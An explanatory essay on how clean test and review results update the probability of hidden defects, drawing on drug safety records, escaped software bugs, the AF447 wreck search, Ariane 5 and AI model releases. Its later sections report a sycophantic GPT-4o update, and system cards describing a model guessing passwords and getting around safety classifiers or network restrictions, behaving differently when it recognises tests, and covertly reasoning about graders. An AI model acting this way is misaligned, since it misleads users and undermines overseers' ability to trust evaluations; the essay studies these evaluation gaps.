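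Downing and colleagues found safety events 2.2 times as often among drugs that had received accelerated approval, a faster route for treatments of serious conditions, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.21. Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline had 1.9 times as many events as others. Events were also more frequent among biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) and psychiatric drugs. Fricker reports on the cancer news site ecancer that 60% of psychiatric drugs had an event, compared with 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases.

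The result for accelerated approval may reflect a higher miss probability. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* notes that the FDA's faster routes often allow approval based on fewer and shorter trials. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many events as the rest. The FDA may finish quickly when the evidence for a drug is straightforward, and take until the deadline when it has doubts. In that case, review length would depend on both the prior and the reviewers' thoroughness, and a record of approved drugs can't separate the two.

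A newer record shows how much the rate of safety events depends on how they are defined. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that the FDA took later safety action on 36 (69%) of the 52 cancer drugs it granted accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. That is more than twice the rate Downing and colleagues found, but 33 of the 52 drugs had received new entries under "warnings and precautions", which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 (23%) had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a withdrawal. This is close to the older figure for cancer and blood drugs, although the newer drugs have probably had less time for problems to emerge.

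### Faults that escaped testing

Software projects often record both the defects that developers caught before release and those that escaped. In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of mature open-source projects written in C, C++ and Java. They found 7,128 defects that had escaped into released software and compared them with an equal number that developers had caught earlier, drawn at random from the same projects. They sorted the defects into the two groups automatically, using each report's labels, wording and submitter. When they checked 400 of these classifications by hand, they found 12 mistakes.

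The clearest difference was the age of the code. The effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen escaped defect is in an older function than a randomly chosen caught one about 81% of the time in C and C++, and 69% of the time in Java. In C and C++, escaped defects were also more common in functions that developers had changed heavily and that had contained more defects before. Code size and complexity made little difference in any of these languages. Escaped defects took a median of 25 days to resolve in C and C++ and 28 in Java, compared with 14 days for caught defects in both.

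Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code comes to rely on unwritten assumptions, which a programmer can break with a change that looks correct and passes every test. This is plausible, but the comparison itself produces part of the age difference. A function that has never been in a release can't contain an escaped defect, so the newest code can appear only among the caught defects.

The study compares defects with other defects, so it is evidence about m rather than p. It doesn't show that old code is more likely to be defective, which would be surprising given the record of rockets. Old code may have few defects left, most of them hard to find because developers have already removed the easy ones.

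A record of both caught and escaped defects gives an estimate of the miss probability, m. Before drawing their equal samples, Cotroneo and colleagues had 186,392 caught defects and 7,128 escaped ones, so 3.7% of the known defects had escaped. The true m could be quite different, because nobody knows how many escaped defects users have yet to discover, and the researchers discarded reports they could not classify with confidence.

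In *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, Bloomfield and Guerra examined a safety-critical program of about 1,500 lines. For each type of check, they divided the number of faults it had found by the number found at that stage or later. They treat this ratio as an upper limit on the share of faults the check caught, because it leaves out faults that were never found. The code and design reviews caught at most about 30% of the faults, while published figures for other projects ranged from 40% to 90%. An assessor who had used a typical industry figure of 80% would have estimated that the reviews missed 20% of the faults, when they really missed about 70% or more.

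### Setting the prior for the next product

Companies that build safety-critical software often argue that people should trust a new system because their earlier ones have worked for years without failing. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues turn this argument into a calculation. They assume that the company's development process produces perfect systems an unknown share s of the time, so the prior probability that the next system has a fault is 1 − s.

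In the simplest version, every imperfect system has the same failure rate, θ. A system from the process then handles n demands without a failure with probability s + (1 − s)(1 − θ)^n. If k systems have each done so, the probability of the whole record is

[s + (1 − s)(1 − θ)^n]^k

An assessor can use this in Bayes' rule to learn about s. In one example, the assessor starts with a 5% chance that s is below 90% and a 10% chance that it is below 99%. Imperfect systems fail once in 1,000 demands, and each earlier system has handled 10,000 demands without a failure, so the earlier systems are almost certainly all perfect. If s were 90%, the company would have a 35% chance of producing ten perfect systems in a row, but only a 0.5% chance of producing fifty.

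The middle columns of the table give the worst-case doubts, calculated by conservative Bayesian inference. The last column gives the resulting upper limit on p for the next system.

| Earlier systems, all without failure | Doubt that s is at least 90% | Doubt that s is at least 99% | Highest prior probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 7.1% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 0.05% | 5.3% | 1.5% |

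The limit in the last column uses the worst case in each range: every system has a fault if s is below 90%, one in ten does if s is between 90% and 99%, and one in a hundred does if s is higher. With fifty earlier systems, p is at most 1.5%. If a review that misses 20% of faults then found none, the remaining probability of a fault would fall to about 0.3%.

A million clean demands on each of the same ten systems, instead of 10,000, would still have left the first doubt at 2.1%. The assessor already knows that these ten are almost certainly perfect, and needs further systems to learn how often the process produces perfect ones. The amount of testing per system matters more when imperfect systems rarely fail. If they fail once in a million demands, fifty systems with 10,000 clean demands each lower the 5% doubt only to 4.8%, while fifty with a million each lower it to 0.3%.

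Zhao and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that all imperfect systems have one known failure rate. Their fuller model allows any mixture of rates, but the assessor must then also judge R, the probability that the process produces an imperfect system that still passes its n tests. The probability of k clean records becomes (s + R)^k, so a long run of successes could mean that s or R is high.

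If the assessor makes only one minimal statement about s and one about R, ten clean systems can even raise the doubt that s is at least 90%, from 5% to 5.7%. Under the least favourable prior, the company may have a process that makes slightly fewer than 90% of its systems perfect and the rest so reliable that they always pass. Such a process fits a clean record better than one that sometimes produces unreliable systems, so each clean system makes it more likely.

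To learn anything useful, the assessor has to be more specific about s and set an upper limit on R. In one example, a regulator begins with a 10% doubt that s is at least 90%, and fifty earlier systems have clean records. The doubt falls to 0.12% if the regulator is sure that R is below 0.98%, but rises to 11% if the regulator thinks R could be as high as 9.8%. Zhao and colleagues admit that experts will find R hard to judge. They suggest that a company and its regulator could use the model to find out which assumptions they disagree about, instead of arguing about the conclusion.

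### Few cases, doubtful similarity and undiscovered defects

Few companies will ever build fifty similar safety systems. If a company has built ten and all of them proved sound, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of defective systems is still 26%. Zhao and colleagues point out that one component may run in many industrial plants, each making different demands on it. An assessor who wants to know whether the component will work in another plant can treat each existing installation as a separate case.

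Assessors can also find more cases by including less similar designs. Cross and Vesely reached 151 flights by pooling rockets as different as the small, air-launched Pegasus and the Space Shuttle. If half of the designs in a pool have a 1% chance of a defect and the other half have a 19% chance, the pooled record will give an estimate of about 10%, which is wrong for every design.

Zhao and colleagues think the argument from past success is most convincing for a line of products that the same team developed with the same methods and under similar budgets and deadlines. It is less convincing for all programs of a certain size that follow the same industry standard, because a little investigation would probably reveal important differences between them. Some companies may also report failures less reliably than others. Whoever chooses the earlier products may unintentionally pick the successful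 ones.

Even a large and uniform record leaves out defects that nobody has discovered yet. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study of drugs that estimated a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal over 25 years. Half of all new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, so a count that stopped then would have missed about half of them. If the 8 known defects among the 400 approved designs were also only half of the total, r would be 4% instead of 2%. With a miss probability of 20%, p would be 17% instead of 9.3%.

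Recent products are the most troublesome, because they tend to resemble the next one most closely but their defects have had the least time to appear. Assessors can compare products more fairly at the same age. For example, Downing and colleagues estimated that 31% of new drugs have a safety event within ten years of approval. Assessors can't compare drugs approved in 2020 with that figure until 2030.

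## Three cases of a clean result that misled

A record of approved designs can show how often clean results turn out to be wrong, but it seldom shows why. Accounts of individual failures help explain the reasons. In the three cases below, searchers passed over a sunken aircraft, engineers approved software that destroyed a rocket, and a company released a chatbot update with problems its tests had missed.

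### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France airliner flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris disappeared over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. Investigators worked out that it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. Searchers found floating debris and bodies on the sixth day, but took almost two years to find the wreck, about 14,000 feet down.

A search of the seabed works like a review, with the wreck in place of the defect. The prior, p, is the probability that the wreck lies in a given area, and m is the probability that a search of that area misses it if it is there. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe the calculation that guided the final search. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. After each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's probability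 by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This lowers the probability of the searched area and raises the probability of everywhere else.

In 2010 a group of oceanographers used the drift of the bodies and debris to estimate where the aircraft hit the water. They recommended searching a rectangle that they described as a 95% confidence zone. Teams scanned it with sonar that April and May and found nothing. Stone and colleagues estimated that the sonar had a 90% chance of detecting the wreck in any area it covered. If the rectangle really had a 95% chance of containing the wreck, then in 10,000 such cases the wreck would be inside 9,500 times, and the sonar would miss it in 950 of those. It would be outside in the other 500. The search would therefore find nothing in 1,450 cases, and the wreck would be inside the rectangle in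 950 of them, so finding nothing would lower the chance that it was there only from 95% to 65.5%.

The wreck was well outside the rectangle, so the mistake was in the prior. Stone and colleagues considered the ocean currents so uncertain that they gave the drift evidence only 30% of the weight. They gave 35% each to a uniform distribution over the whole circle and to the record of nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude. All nine aircraft had come down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.

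An earlier clean result had misled the searchers more. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried a beacon that was supposed to send out a sound signal underwater for about 40 days. In June and July 2009, two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days and heard nothing. The searchers then turned to sonar, starting in an area the ships had not covered.

Stone and colleagues estimated how likely the ships were to detect a beacon within range, to judge how much evidence the silence provided. They assumed that the ships' sensors had a 90% chance of detecting a working beacon within range, and capped the figure there because manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. Data from earlier crashes suggested that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they were so close together that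 both would survive or neither would, it was 72%. They gave the second possibility three times the weight of the first, which put the overall chance of detection at 77% and m at 23%.

Most of that 23% comes from the 16% chance, under the same assumptions, that both beacons were dead. In that case, the ships could have passed over the wreck any number of times without hearing it.

Suppose that the area covered by the ships had a 40% chance of containing the wreck beforehand, and that a sonar search of everywhere else, with a 90% chance of detection, also found nothing. The probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered would then depend on what the searchers believed about the beacons:

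| Belief about the beacon search | After the beacon search | After the sonar search elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| It could not have missed the wreck | 0% | 0% |
| It had a 77% chance of detecting the wreck | 13.3% | 60.5% |
| Both beacons were dead | 40% | 87.0% |

The real sonar searches covered only part of the circle, but they had a similar effect. Each failed search elsewhere made the area around the last known position more likely again, as long as nobody had ruled it out.

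Stone and colleagues gave the French air accident investigators two maps. One used the 77% figure. The other assumed that both beacons had failed, because the analysts had come to doubt them, and it gave a high probability to the place where the wreck was later found. A new search began near the centre of the circle in 2011 and found the wreck on 3 April, within about a week. Investigators recovered a recorder with its beacon still attached, connected the beacon to a charged battery and got no signal.

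Stone and colleagues say that, in hindsight, they should have made one map from a joint calculation of where the wreck was and whether the beacons worked. Their description of the first map suggests why this matters. They multiplied a point's probability by 0.23 for each ship path within range of it. Two paths would give a miss probability of 5.3%, but this treats the passes as independent, when a beacon that was dead on the first pass would still be dead on the second. With their own figures for beacon survival, the chance of missing the wreck on both passes was about 17%.

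The searchers who moved on in 2009 in effect treated m as much lower than it was. Welsh (2014) points out in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the final search would have failed if its planners had assumed a searched area could not contain the wreck. Stone (2014) agrees in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that the ships had covered the right place, and says they would very probably have detected working beacons. The 80% survival rate may also have been correct. One crash can't show that it was wrong, because an event with a 16% chance will sometimes happen.

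### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The European Space Agency (ESA) and its French counterpart set up an independent board of inquiry. According to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996), one of the board's tasks was to determine whether the pre-flight tests had been appropriate.

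The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One routine aligned the system before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On early Ariane models, this let engineers restart the countdown quickly after a last-minute hold. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

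The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The conversion failed and the unit shut down. An identical backup had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

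Engineers had looked for this kind of error and identified seven variables whose conversion might fail. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or well within the safe range. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project's partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the system's specification, so a reviewer could compare the software with its specification line by line and find nothing wrong.

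The tests had the same gap, because nobody tested the inertial system with Ariane 5's trajectory. When engineers simulated whole flights, they replaced the real unit with a computer model of its output, partly because they regarded the unit as already qualified. The Board concluded that including the real unit would have been feasible and could have exposed the fault. After the accident, as btw.media also recounts, investigators simulated the lost flight's trajectory and reproduced the failure. A test like that before launch would very likely have caught the fault. The tests that engineers ran had almost no chance of catching it, so m was close to 1 and the clean results left the fault's probability almost unchanged.

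The prior was wrong as well. The engineers relied on a record of successful flights, all of which had followed an Ariane 4 trajectory. A hundred such flights without a failure would put the failure rate below 3% by the rule of three, but only for rockets that flew the same way, and the failure rate on Ariane 5's trajectory was 100%. Someone who had started from the record of new rockets, which fail much more often than established ones, would have been less confident.

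Some methods of adjusting for a change in use would also have missed the problem. Bishop's rescaling method compares how often each line of code runs in testing and in service. The faulty conversion ran on every Ariane 4 flight, so by that measure it was well tested, but on Ariane 5 it had to convert a larger number.

The backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software. A second identical unit helps when hardware fails at random, since both are unlikely to fail at once. The Board criticised the Ariane programme for considering only random hardware failures and for assuming that software was correct until shown to be faulty. It also counted the review process among the causes of the accident, because reviewers had not fully analysed the software's limits or noticed that the tests could not reveal them.

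### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review of the update. Automated evaluations measured its performance in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, focused on harm a malicious user might do. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and these users seemed to like it.

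Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. They did not specifically report sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers there were studying related problems. OpenAI chose the good test results over the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

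The automated evaluations covered sycophancy little or not at all. The A/B test may have been worse than uninformative, because people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that 90% of those would do well in the A/B test, compared with 60% of other updates. A good result would then raise the probability that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14.3%.

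The testers' unease was further evidence that the update was sycophantic. If some testers would feel that something was off with 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of others, their unease would raise the probability of sycophancy from 14.3% to 33%. These figures are invented, but they show why a vague complaint from people who can notice a problem may deserve more weight than a good score from a test that can't detect it.

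OpenAI had also underestimated the chance of a problem before the review. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, an effect that testing each change alone could not show.

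The harm was also greater than expected. OpenAI says it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that makes a model that endorses bad decisions more dangerous. It has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. The new tests should lower m for sycophancy, but they can't lower it for problems that nobody has thought to measure.

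### How two system cards argue from tests to risk

AI developers publish *system cards*, reports on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Some cards now include a judgement about *misalignment*, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 rates the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions as "very low", though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview.

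Anthropic assessed Opus 5 by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose risk it had already rated as very low. It judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall, showed no more worrying tendencies and was not good enough at acting covertly to make the tests less trustworthy. It therefore saw no reason to raise the rating. Fable 5's rating was itself an update of an assessment of Mythos Preview, so an error in that assessment could carry over to both later models.

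In that earlier document, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors created significant risk at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Opus 5's main behavioural test was an automated audit of about 3,200 sessions, in which one AI model created situations that might tempt Opus 5 to misbehave and another scored its behaviour. Opus 5 scored better than recent models on most measures. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models and are often hard to interpret in absolute terms. The scores can support the claim that Opus 5 behaves better than its predecessors, but they don't show how likely a dangerous model would be to pass.

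Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In one case, an early version guessed common passwords after being logged out of a service. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete a user's task in these cases and found no sign of an independent goal. The monitoring detected no deliberate underperformance on tests and no long-term deception, but these results exclude anything the monitors missed.

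The card names several weaknesses in the assessment, including that a model may behave better when it recognises a test than it would in real use. Opus 5 voiced suspicions of being tested less often than several recent models did, but Anthropic did not know why. Analysis of its internal activity also found cases where it seemed to be thinking about a grader without saying so. Anthropic used real computer systems and copies of its own code to make the tests more realistic. It thought the model's awareness of being tested was unlikely to have seriously distorted the conclusions.

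Anthropic also asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft was honest but barely covered situations in which Opus 5 directs other AI agents. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 could pass on those agents' claims without checking them. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable and plans to study these situations.

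Claude models also ran the audit sessions, scored them and summarised about one and a half million episodes from training. If they share weaknesses with Opus 5, they could all miss the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, which reduces this risk to the extent that its methods differ. AuditBench showed, using planted behaviours, that an AI auditor's success can also vary greatly with the kind of behaviour it is looking for.

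By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

Opus 5.5 nevertheless had the best audit scores of any model Anthropic had tested. The estimate of risk can rise even when test results improve. Suppose the prior probability of serious hidden misalignment is 1% and an audit misses half of cases. A clean result then leaves about a 0.5% chance. If news of incidents raises the prior to 3%, an improved audit that misses only 40% of cases still leaves about 1.2%. The incidents might also be evidence that audits miss more than expected, which would raise the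 figure further.

The Opus 5.5 card bases its rating on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which makes its argument in a series of claims. One is that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Three of the four claims supporting it concern how likely such misalignment was before any assessment: they draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. The fourth relies on the alignment assessment. Other claims concern what would happen if a model were misaligned, including whether it could act covertly and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

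This structure is more informative than a list of tests a model passed, because a critic can dispute the prior separately from the coverage. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. Models might be better at covert action, or more often aware of being tested, than Anthropic believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger. Some misalignment might appear only in particular circumstances, and be both harder to find and more harmful than expected.

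The audit has grown from about 1,600 scenarios for Opus 5 to roughly 2,000, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that its alignment tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, but still have limits. It also says that outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, tested the model before release. Scenarios based on past incidents close known gaps, as OpenAI's sycophancy tests do, but Ariane 5's engineers also knew what kind of error to look for and still failed to test the conditions that produced it.

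### Mechanisms without rates

The search for flight 447, Ariane 5 and the GPT-4o update are well documented because something went wrong. A successful launch doesn't get the same kind of inquiry. Ten detailed reports of missed defects might come from 100 clean reviews or from 100,000, and the reports would read the same either way, so we can't use them to estimate r.

The three cases also cannot show how much a particular weakness in a review raises the risk. Investigators who start from a failure will usually find shortcuts and unchecked assumptions, but successful projects may have just as many. To learn whether a weakness matters, an assessor has to know how often it was present when nothing went wrong. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never failed because of it. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but its account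 examines the review of only one in detail.

Selection can also make a method look better than it is. Stone and colleagues mention two earlier searches that used the Bayesian approach, for the submarine *Scorpion* and the steamship *Central America*. Both succeeded, but people are less likely to write up a search that found nothing, so a list of famous successes is weak evidence of how often the method works. Stone and colleagues also argue that a Bayesian plan in 2010 could have saved up to a year, but they were judging their own method and already knew where the wreck was.

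A case report can still change an assessor's estimate of m by revealing a way for defects to escape. After flight 447, anyone planning a search for beacons has a reason to ask how often both beacons fail together, and they need a record of crashes to find out. For searches in general, a similar record may already exist. The US Coast Guard uses similar Bayesian software every day to look for people and boats lost at sea, and assessors could use its logs to count how often the missing turned up in an area that searchers had already covered.
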